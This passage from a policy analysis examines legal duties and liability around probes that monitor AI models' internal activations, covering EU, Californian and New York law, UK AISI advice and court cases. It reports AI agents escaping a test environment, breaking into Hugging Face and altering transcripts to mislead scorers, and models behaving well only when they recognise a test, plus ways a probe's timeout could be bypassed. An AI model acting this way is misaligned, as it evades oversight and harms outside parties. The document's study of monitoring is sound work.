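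| Instrument | Duties that could involve a diagnostic | Whom it binds | Mention of a model's internals | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Event logs, human oversight, monitoring after release | Companies that build or use listed systems | Parameters, for some inspections | Apply from December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | Developers, with the strictest duties for the most capable models | Source code, for official evaluations | In force since August 2, 2025 |
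| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Monitoring after release, access for outside evaluators | Companies that sign it | Hidden chains of thought, in its rules on monitoring | In use, voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, incident reports | Mainly large developers | Weights, as something to protect | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Large developers | Weights, as something to protect | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
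| NIST's report on monitoring | None | Nobody | Sets no rules for any technique | Published March 2026 |

### The EU's high-risk rules

The AI Act's most detailed duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are mainly AI in regulated products and AI used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, credit and border control. The duties for the listed purposes were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. This regulation is already law, unlike the GDPR amendments in the same package, and entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need were late. The standards bodies had finished only one, on quality management, by October 2026, according to the European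 Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

A probe that looks for cyberattacks in Gemini or Claude is probably not high-risk, because that purpose isn't on the list. Neither is the hospital administrator's programming assistant. But the list includes systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour, which would cover the insurer's loyalty probe. Since the insurer built the probe for its own use, it would have the duties of both a builder and an operator. It would have to test the probe's accuracy and assign competent people to oversee it. It would also have to notify the workers and their representatives, as the European Commission's *Article 26* summarises. If the insurer installs the probe before December 2027, it may avoid most of these duties until it significantly changes the design, because the Act largely exempts systems already in use.

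*Article 12 Record-Keeping*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify a risk. A flag could be such an event, but the rule doesn't require companies to store activations. *Article 26*, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires operators to keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. The insurer therefore couldn't normally delete a flag as soon as a manager had read it, but it could delete the activations behind the flag immediately.

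Article 14, on human oversight, comes closest to describing a diagnostic. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to trust it automatically, and interpret its output correctly, using any available interpretation tools. The article doesn't require anyone to build a probe, but it does matter when the probe is itself the high-risk system. An overseer who sees only "0.73, likely to resign" can't interpret that output correctly, but might if they also see that three quarters of the flagged staff had no plans to leave.

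Article 72 requires the builder to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring builders to retest a probe. The requirement covers the insurer's 400 claims handlers but not the millions of people whose requests pass through a misuse probe.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fall under a separate part of the Act, which covers general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A developer can present a probe as one way it reduces a risk, and should then be able to show that the probe works.

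The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Under Article 92, it can appoint independent experts and request access to a model through the ordinary interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Reading activations would plausibly count as such a means, though no court has ruled on this. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

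The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) describes in more detail how developers can comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Only official standards, not the code, can create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. The European Parliament notes that as of October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

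The code's safety chapter suggests several ways to monitor a model after release, including watching aspects of the model that outsiders can't see, such as hidden chains of thought. Activations fit that description too. The same measure requires signatories, with some exceptions, to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable model versions, the chains of thought, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. It doesn't list activations, so it gives evaluators no right to read them.

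### California, New York and NIST

SB 53 applies mainly to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer must also follow its framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For example, SB 53 requires a developer to retest every probe after each model update only if its framework says it will.

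The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer might discover the deception through a deception probe. If the probe misses it, the developer has nothing to report, and its record looks the same as that of a developer whose model behaved well. Whether such incidents are reported therefore depends on the probe's false negative rate, which the law doesn't require anyone to publish.

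SB 53 also covers risks from models that a developer uses only internally, and developers must regularly send summaries of their assessments to the state. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* discusses an analysis of who does this work. Each company may have someone responsible for the assessments and summaries, but outsiders can't tell who.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It adds nothing specific about internal diagnostics.

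NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published a report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, based on three workshops and a literature review. It describes best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as "nascent". NIST's announcement, *New Report*, contrasts this with the monitoring of ordinary software, which is established in fields such as cybersecurity. There is not yet an American standard that a company could cite to defend its use of a probe.

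### What the UK institute recommends

Britain's AISI has given developers non-binding advice that is more specific than any of these laws. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that the institute isn't seeking to mandate requirements but hopes best practice will later inform formal standards.

The May 2026 report *Loss of oversight* draws on interviews with 25 experts and identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four places to look for signs of trouble: activations, chains of thought, actions, and messages between AI systems. It warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely measure the properties they depend on.

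Taylor, who co-wrote the report, summarises its four main recommendations. Developers should use varied techniques, including probes. They should measure and report changes in the properties that their monitoring relies on, and forecast whether those properties will last, so that safety arguments "do not silently expire". They should keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, and save enough logs to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. They should also fund research into new methods in case the current ones fail.

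Under the second recommendation, a developer whose safety case relies on a probe should say so and explain what would make the probe stop working. Taylor also wants researchers to find out which monitoring methods are likely to fail together. Without knowing this, a developer with three probes may have only one effective safeguard. Taylor's other question for researchers is whether concepts change inside a model during training in ways that make new probes harder to build.

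A company can easily follow the recommendation on logs for its own AI agents. Following it for customers' conversations is harder, because a developer can't replay a conversation it has promised not to keep. The customer could keep the transcript and supply it after an incident, provided the developer still has the version of the model that produced it.

AISI's December 2026 primer defines monitorability as how well we can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. It describes monitoring as a way to prevent harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review, and best practice as part of the solution to the technical problems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that AISI has tracked properties that bear on monitorability in its tests of new models since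 May, and that many of them are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

### Evaluators inside the companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), outlines possible legislation for the most advanced AI developers. Two of its five principles concern outside scrutiny. One is mandatory testing and auditing, and the other is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's.

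Parts of the proposal already exist as voluntary practice, though it isn't law. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported Anthropic's commitment in September, and by November the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei says a White House accord on superintelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. An earlier proposal, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asked each leading developer to have at least one independent evaluator publish a review of its tests and risk reports. It also asked governments and industry to make sure evaluators have funding and sufficient access to models.

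Whether embedded evaluators would see activations depends on which employees' level of access they get. Interpretability researchers can read activations, but sales staff can't. Amodei writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it", which favours a broad reading of employee-level access. But under a narrow reading, a company could comply by giving evaluators access to its offices and finished test reports. Legislation should therefore name activations, probes and thresholds.

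monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose a more precise task for these evaluators. The proposal comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and has announced a pilot with OpenAI. A developer would make specific claims about the monitors on its internal AI agents, and the evaluators would test them. The first claim is that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses its agents. Others are that the monitors would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted.

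Testing claims is better than asking for a general opinion, because a claim can be shown to be false. Suppose a company claims that probes cover all its agents. If an evaluator lists 40 internal projects that use agents and finds that four run on a server without probes, the claim is false, however accurate the probes are on the other 36.

### Reviewing the diagnostic itself

A review of a probe should begin with a written purpose that states what the probe detects, what a flag may lead to and who may see the flag. The GDPR already requires a specified purpose for processing the personal data involved. Anthropic's list of subjects that cause Fable 5 to switch models is a partial public example. No company appears to publish a separate purpose for each probe.

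Next, someone other than the builder should hold a test set. A team that tries many designs on the same examples will tend to pick one that did well by chance. Suppose a team tests 100 probes on the same 100 attacks, each probe has a true miss rate of 10%, and their errors are independent. More likely than not, the best probe will miss 3 or fewer. On 100 new attacks, it would miss about 10. The team could therefore honestly report a 3% miss rate when the true rate is 10%.

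OpenAI says the checks on its own monitors include tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming (hiring or assigning people to attack the system). These tests are useful, but they are the company's own, while Apollo's proposal would bring in independent testers. No developer has publicly adopted the full arrangement, in which outsiders keep the test examples for a live probe hidden from its builders.

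Approval of new probe targets matters because probes are so easy to add. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that a company's internal auditors, working separately from the teams they examine, could check areas such as monitoring, access controls and release decisions. New probe targets would fit easily into that list, but no developer has published a rule requiring someone outside the engineering team to approve them. German works councils have a similar approval power over workplace monitoring.

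Approval also has to be reversible. In the analysis that Help Net Security describes, one named role could approve a model for temporary use before an audit had finished, but nobody was named in the public record as able to withdraw the approval. A company could make the same mistake with a probe by naming the person who switches it on without naming anyone who can switch it off.

A probe needs to be re-validated after a model update because its weights fit one model's activations. The toy probe with weights (2, −1, 0.5) gives 3.5 for the activation (1.5, 0, 1). Suppose an updated model represents the same prompt with the same three numbers in a different order, (0, 1, 1.5). The probe now gives −0.25, and a prompt that used to be flagged goes through. Real updates rarely just reorder the numbers, but the software would give no error message either way. AISI's advice to keep measuring the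 properties that oversight depends on supports such retesting. No developer has published a rule that a probe must pass its tests again before an updated model goes live.

Of these practices, companies have come closest to adopting access logs. Anthropic records each time a reviewer opens a flagged conversation from Fable 5, in a log that its staff can't alter. A similar log should cover scores and activations, since an employee could search for every account with a high suicide score without opening a conversation. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* includes logging among the things that auditors could examine. No developer has publicly extended the practice to scores.

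The public learns about error rates mostly from research papers such as Google's, which describe a probe at one moment and on chosen data. No developer publishes regular error rates for a probe on live traffic. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets up a voluntary process for disclosing cases in which models behaved in unexpected or worrying ways, and the company released six reports with it in September 2026. Such reports help researchers understand what can go wrong, but they can't replace error rates, because no one can tell from six known cases how many others the monitors missed.

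### A file that reviewers can read

In all these reviews, the reviewers need something specific to examine. Those who aren't programmers will struggle with the code that runs a probe, and a general description may leave out important details. The settings file in the Undercurrent library is a useful compromise between the two.

One of Khatri's examples sets up two probes, "guard" and "monitor". Guard reads layer 16 at the last token of the prompt and can stop the request. The software also stops the request if guard takes longer than 250 milliseconds. Monitor reads three layers at every other token of the reply and never blocks.

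The file shows a reviewer when each probe reads activations, whether it can interrupt a user, and what happens if it is too slow. It also makes changes easy to spot. For example, changing the first probe's timeout rule from "abort" to "continue" would let an attacker who could slow the probe down get past it. That change is a single word in the file, and software that compares two versions would highlight it.

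But a reviewer who approved only this file would miss important changes. In Khatri's simplest example, the threshold is in the probe's code, so someone could lower it from 500 to 50, stopping many more requests, without changing the file. The reviewer also couldn't tell what the probe was trained on from the name "guard", any more than from "wellbeing". The library can check that a file is valid, but a valid file may still describe a harmful or useless probe.

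A company could solve this by attaching the file to a longer record and approving the two together. For a cyberattack probe, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Detect requests for help with cyberattacks |
| What a flag may lead to | A second automated check, and nothing else |
| What the probe reads | Layer 16, last token of the prompt |
| Probe and threshold | A digital fingerprint of the weights and training data; 0.7 |
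| Model | The exact version used in testing |
| Test results | Errors by language, length and subject, measured by someone outside the team |
| Who sees scores, and for how long | Safety reviewers, until any appeal ends |
| Approval | Two named people, one from outside the engineering team |
| Expiry | The next model update |

A digital fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. The server could refuse to load a probe whose fingerprint, threshold or model version didn't match an approved record. The expiry line would then keep the probe from running on an updated model until someone had re-validated it. If the probe guards against serious harm, the company should re-validate it before the update, so that the model never runs without the probe.

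A shorter version of the record should also be available for operators, who need the purpose, possible consequences and error rates but not the layer or exact threshold. An outside evaluator needs the full record and a way to confirm that the live servers are using it.

### Should outsiders see activations?

An outsider with ordinary access to Claude can send prompts and count refusals, but this reveals little about a probe. In Anthropic's trial, the second check cleared more than 99% of the exchanges that the probe sent on. Even if every final flag had led to a refusal, an outsider would have seen refusals for less than 1% of those exchanges. They also couldn't have told whether a harmful prompt got through because the probe missed it or the second check cleared it.

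Access to internals matters even more when an evaluator wants to know whether the model itself is safe. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception may behave well when it recognises a test and differently afterwards. Apollo expects this behaviour to become harder to detect as models get better at hiding that they have recognised a test. An evaluator who sees only behaviour may therefore approve a model that behaved well only during the test. Activations can sometimes reveal that the model recognised the test, as Anthropic found with its natural language autoencoders.

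When certain high-risk systems need independent certification, the EU's AI Act lets the certifying body request access to the trained model and its parameters if every other reasonable way of checking has failed. The rule covers few systems, but it shows that commercial secrecy needn't be an absolute barrier to such access.

Developers have good reasons to be careful about who gets deep access. Each additional person with that access is someone a criminal or a foreign intelligence service could bribe, threaten or hack, and Anthropic asks developers to guard against both insider and outside threats. Someone who could see a probe's live scores could also practise getting past it.

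However, few of an evaluator's questions would require copying raw activations to an outside computer. To measure a probe's error rates, an evaluator can write 10,000 prompts, keep the correct labels secret, and have the developer's software return one score for each prompt. The evaluator should be present for the test, because otherwise the developer could run a better probe than the one its customers get. To find out whether a model recognises when it is being tested, the evaluator may need to train a new probe, but can do so on the developer's machines and take away only the results.

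Trade secrecy is a weaker objection when evaluators work this way. Activations can reveal the number and size of a model's layers, which a competitor might like to know. Redwood Research addressed a similar problem in a proposal about opaque serial depth, which is roughly how much step-by-step computation a model can do without writing anything readable. Under the proposal, companies would publish approximate figures for all their most capable models, including internal prototypes. A third party would verify the figures by interviewing employees, without needing to see any model's design. Employees could also tell the third party confidentially if a figure was false.

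Interviews can establish a fact about a model's design that many employees know. They are less suitable for establishing a probe's error rate, because employees may be wrong about it, so someone has to test the probe. SB 53 offers a sensible way to handle publication. Under the law, a developer may remove trade secrets from its published documents, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

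User privacy is the hardest objection to answer. Activations from a real conversation can reveal most of its text, so studying them can expose people's messages to another stranger. For many tests, the evaluator can use invented prompts or conversations from volunteers instead. Research on a company's own AI agents also raises fewer privacy problems, since those conversations contain mostly the company's work.

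Invented prompts can't show how often a probe wrongly flags real users. To measure this, the evaluator could choose a random sample of flags without seeing the conversations. The developer's authorised reviewers would then label the sample, and the evaluator would check the labels for users who have agreed to outside review. Those users may differ from everyone else, so the check is imperfect. If a business customer keeps its own text, its staff would have to do the labelling, and a hospital or law firm may reasonably refuse. Whoever publishes the error rate should then state which customers it leaves out.

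## Who answers when a diagnostic fails, or when its warning is ignored?

A published error rate covers thousands of cases but doesn't establish who should answer for an error in any one of them. No court appears to have ruled on a failure by a probe or a natural language autoencoder. The best guide is a handful of cases involving monitors that read text, images or network traffic. In several, the software raised a warning and people failed to act on it.

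Several steps have to succeed before a warning prevents harm. Suppose 100 of a company's AI tasks are heading towards serious harm. The monitor isn't running on 20 of them, and it misses 10% of the other 80, so it flags 72. Reviewers wrongly dismiss a quarter of those flags, and managers decide not to act on a third of the remaining 54. The company stops 36 of the 100 tasks, though someone who knew only that the monitor misses 10% would expect it to stop 90.

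Different people control these steps, and responsibility should follow control.

| Who | What they control | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of the probe | Training examples, tests and advice on use | Weaknesses it knew about and didn't disclose |
| Developer | The model, and usually the threshold and the response to a flag | Mistakes that adequate testing would have found |
| Operator | What users see and, on its own servers, every setting | Its settings, and complaints it fails to pass on |
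| Reviewer | The decision on a single flag | Dismissing a clear warning despite having the time and information to judge it |
| Executive | Thresholds, staffing, and which systems have a monitor | Limits that made the reviewers' mistakes likely |

Reviewers rarely pay compensation themselves, because the law usually makes employers liable for mistakes that staff make at work. That is fair, since a reviewer who gets 20 seconds per flag didn't set that limit.

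### A false flag harms someone

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* in 2022 that Google's software flagged the photos as child sexual abuse material. Google closed the father's account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account, and he lost years of emails and photos.

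Google's software examined the images, not a language model's activations, but a probe could make the same kind of mistake because the photos didn't show why the father had taken them. The classifier's builders are the least responsible, since some false flags are unavoidable. Whoever wrote or applied Google's rules on restoring accounts is responsible for the decision to keep his account closed after the police had cleared him.

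Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies are involved. A probe might wrongly flag the hospital administrator's security scripts, leading the developer to suspend the software firm's access. The hospital has a contract only with the firm. The developer should answer for the suspension, and the firm for any delay in passing on the hospital's evidence. If a vendor built the probe and knew that it flagged security questions ten times as often as ordinary ones, the vendor should have told the developer.

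In the EU, a person harmed by a false flag can claim compensation under the GDPR if the company broke the regulation, for instance by refusing to correct the record. The claim can cover distress as well as lost money. In *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that the person must show actual damage, not just a breach, but that the damage doesn't have to be serious.

### A harm is missed

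OpenAI had already banned a ChatGPT account belonging to the person who killed eight people in and near a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The shooter got around the ban by opening a second account (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI either missed the shooter's return or didn't stop it. No public report suggests that a probe of the model's internal states was involved.

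A claimant in a negligence case generally has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it didn't take reasonable care, and that this caused the harm. Every detector misses something, so a miss alone doesn't prove carelessness, and a court would look at the precautions around the detector. A company that kept relying only on the probe after measuring a weakness like the 42% miss rate for evasive attacks in Google's tests would have a weaker defense than one that had added a second check.

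The American judge Learned Hand offered a rough test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a company's automated checks leave 1,000 flagged conversations a month, and one comes from a person who will cause $10 million of harm. Reading all 1,000 would cost $10,000 and have a 50% chance of preventing the harm. The expected benefit is $5 million, so failing to read them would be negligent under this test.

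The company could instead report all 1,000 people to the police without reading anything. If an investigation costs each of the 999 innocent people $20,000 in legal fees, lost work and distress, the total is about $20 million, far more than the benefit even if the police always prevented the harm. The same flags can therefore create a duty to read but no duty to report. Courts don't usually calculate like this, and people will disagree about the numbers, but the comparison shows why a flag alone can't settle whether a company was negligent.

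### A warning is ignored

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. According to their complaint, OpenAI's moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but the company didn't end the conversations or alert anyone. The software assessed text and images, not the model's activations. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had broken its rules and got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

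If the complaint is right about the flags, the detection worked but the company had set up no adequate response. Some of the flags may have been mistakes, but a person who opened the conversations would soon have known which. The failure would then lie with whoever decided what should follow a flag.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, people read the flagged conversations. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reported the plaintiffs' claim that two OpenAI employees saw a credible threat of serious harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI has said the threat didn't meet its threshold for telling the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province's own lawsuit alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders overruled the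 safety staff. The lawsuit bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*. Public accounts don't establish whether the system that flagged the account read text or activations.

OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits in federal court in California over the shooting. In September, it argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. On November 18, it asked the judge to dismiss them all, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. Mark Stacey, a plaintiff whose wife died at the school, relies on the *Tarasoff* duty of therapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a role similar to a therapist's for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

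OpenAI is right that the comparison between a chatbot and a therapist is weak. The comparison fits the reviewers better, because *Tarasoff* depended on a professional recognising a danger, and the plaintiffs say two people at OpenAI did. The First Amendment argument also seems to address what ChatGPT told the shooter more than what OpenAI didn't tell the police. But if a court finds a duty to warn, companies will protect themselves by reporting more people, and most of the extra reports may be about people who would never have hurt anyone.

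Citing an internal threshold doesn't settle the matter either, because the plaintiffs are in effect challenging that threshold. If the allegations are true, the reviewers did their job, and the leaders who set the threshold or overruled them should answer for the result.

OpenAI also received warnings about its own models. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and many were looking for a way to cheat. The timeline below comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

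| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A network monitor raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of a shared software store, and shut it down |
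| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover its agents' role |

The June monitor read network traffic, so it was neither a text monitor nor an internal diagnostic. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed and failed to act on several warnings. The on-call staff's mistake was understandable, because an agent taking a hacking test is supposed to look like a hacker, but they needed to ask whether it was hacking something outside the test. Another team had seen the message board in May, but the incident-response leaders still didn't grasp its importance in July.

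OpenAI has since changed the default from continuing to pausing. When a serious flag reaches its staff, it expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is false. This is a good rule for a company's own agents, since a mistaken pause mainly harms the company. OpenAI is also clarifying who has the authority to pause a run, notify outsiders and approve a restart, which suggests that this wasn't clear enough in June.

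Anthropic's reviewers made a similar mistake during training when they dismissed, as false positives, some of the flags that automated monitors had raised about flawed training environments. As a result, Anthropic kept using those environments for longer than it should have. The company doesn't say whether the monitors read text or activations. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms come to expect them, and Anthropic was also creating environments faster than its staff could check them, so whoever set that pace shares responsibility for the dismissals.

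### The diagnostic was not running

OpenAI also had a text monitor that read the agents' chains of thought. It could have helped, but it wasn't running on the hacking tests. Until then, OpenAI had used it mainly on internal programming work. OpenAI says the current version would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

This is plausible, but it gives the monitor too much credit. OpenAI revised the system after the incident, so the incident isn't a fair test of it. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody stopped the run after the June alert.

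OpenAI had good reason to switch off the safeguards that block hacking, because the test was measuring what the models could do. That reason didn't apply to a monitor that only watches. Whoever approves a test without those safeguards should have to confirm separately that the monitors are on.

It can also be unclear which of two companies is responsible for monitoring. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed on July 30 took place in an outside tester's environment, where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally used software to review only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. It now asks outside testers to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and to end any run that goes beyond its permitted scope. A written agreement of this kind at least establishes who is responsible for monitoring.

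### What the investigators could see

OpenAI invited two outside groups to examine the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included chains of thought. They found that around 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

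Some of this evidence was unreliable. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to alter them. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command, though always on a small scale. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. An investigator assigning blame would need to know which set of records is complete.

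Activations could have provided a partly independent check, but nobody appears to have used them. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that neither investigation mentions activations or interpretability. METR couldn't query the research model responsible for most of the attack, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry admits that tools for reading such long, complicated episodes are immature, so access might not have answered the main questions. But OpenAI kept the model in restricted storage and could still use the transcripts to replay important moments under supervision.

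OpenAI also limited the investigation's scope, excluding the earlier incidents in training and its own response, which matter most for deciding who ignored a warning. It could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments, and reported that it knew of no important redactions beyond those it disclosed. The investigation was a useful study of what the agents did, but it wasn't designed to judge the people in charge of them.

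### When a setting decides who is responsible

An active probe can still fail to read anything in time. The operator of an inline probe in the Undercurrent library decides in advance whether the reply continues or stops when this happens. Khatri considers continuing appropriate for quality checks and stopping appropriate for safety checks.

Operators have a commercial reason to let replies through. On a busy server running vLLM, a timed wait for one slow probe delays every request in the same batch, including other customers'. As a safeguard, the library by default stops applying the time limit after five failures in a row and waits for the probe. It logs a warning, but the settings file would still show the original rule, which could confuse an investigator.

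Asynchronous probes don't delay the reply, but they can fall behind and lose data. Khatri tested one that deliberately paused for a tenth of a second on each activation, about twice as long as the model needed to produce a token. Its queue could hold only four activations.

| When the queue is full | Activations read | Activations dropped | Effect on the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest (the default) | 479 | 529 | Little or none |
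| Drop the newest | 503 | 505 | Little or none |
| Wait for the probe | 1,008 | 0 | Model's output rate falls by 53% |

Khatri designed this test to overload the probe and ran it with a small model on a laptop, so we can't use it to estimate how much data a real service would lose. But it does show that a missing flag can mean the probe never read the relevant words. If the hospital's software firm ran such a probe and an attacker used the assistant to write malware, the firm might tell investigators that its probe found nothing when the probe had read less than half of the conversation.

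The firm couldn't easily claim it didn't know about the dropped activations, because the library counts them. It also couldn't put much of the blame on the library, since Khatri warns that a probe should never be the only safety control and that users are responsible for the probe's quality. A vendor that sold the firm a probe too slow for its servers would share the blame, especially if the vendor had called the default settings safe. The company that trained the open model had no part in these choices.

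### Does looking make a company easier to sue?

Negligence depends partly on what a company knew, so a company could try to protect itself by not looking. American law once rewarded not looking. In 1991, a New York court found that the online service CompuServe wasn't liable for a defamatory newsletter it hadn't reviewed. In 1995, another New York court held that Prodigy, a competitor of CompuServe, could be liable for a defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its forums. Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act the following year, partly to remove that penalty for moderating.

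Honesty after an incident can also hurt a company. OpenAI's statement that a monitor would have caught the intrusion earlier is close to what a claimant would need to prove. US courts don't allow someone to prove negligence by showing that a company improved its safety afterwards, because that would discourage improvements, but this rule doesn't always cover the company's own analysis of what went wrong. METR acknowledges that it was aware it might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected its judgement calls in editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions.

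Ignorance isn't a complete defence, since courts also ask what a company should have known. As probes become cheap and common, a company that refuses to use them will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. But the legal pressure to use them builds slowly and depends on victims being able to sue.

A safe harbour, a legal rule that protects companies that meet certain conditions, could work faster. US law on child sexual abuse material has one. Online services must report apparent material they become aware of but don't have to look for it, and they have broad protection from lawsuits over their reports. Searching is voluntary partly because the Fourth Amendment restricts government searches. If the law forced companies to search, courts might treat them as government agents and exclude the evidence.

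The weakness of this model is that a company can avoid the duty to report by not looking. The San Francisco father's case also shows how the protection can harm an innocent person. For failures by a company's own models, aviation is a better example. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule could protect a developer that runs a deception probe and promptly reports what it finds. It shouldn't protect a developer that found a problem and did nothing, because it would then cover the failures alleged in the Raine and Tumbler Ridge cases.

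A duty to monitor would be more direct. It makes most sense for agents that can reach outside systems, because the people those agents might harm have no contract with the developer and no way to check on the agents. It makes less sense for private conversations in general, because companies would have to inspect everyone's.

Current proposals on reporting would miss some of the most informative cases. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026. It would require developers to report events such as ten or more deaths, or a model hiding its actions from monitoring, unless they happened during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face intrusion began in a structured test. Europe's reporting rules may have a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging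 Face breach* notes that they may not cover the model that carried out most of the intrusion, which OpenAI used only internally.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. A claimant has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless, as negligence law would require. Software now clearly counts as a product, and the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product. A company that sells a faulty probe could therefore be liable together with the developer that built it into an assistant. Neither company can use a contract to limit what the injured person may claim.

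The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If Undercurrent qualifies, an operator that builds it into a commercial product would be liable for its defects.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm or a misuse probe is, courts must consider whether it failed to do so. One missed attack wouldn't necessarily make a probe defective, because people aren't entitled to expect a perfect detector. A developer that advertised near-perfect protection would be easier to hold liable, because courts also consider how a company presented its product.

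Under the directive, people but not companies can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data they don't use for work. Suppose a developer's probe misses an attack that shuts down a hospital, and a patient is injured as a result. The patient could sue the developer without having used its assistant, and the attacker's part in the harm wouldn't reduce what the developer owes. The patient would still have to show that the defect caused the injury, which would be difficult if the attacker could have used another model. A security worker who loses only income because of a false flag couldn't claim.

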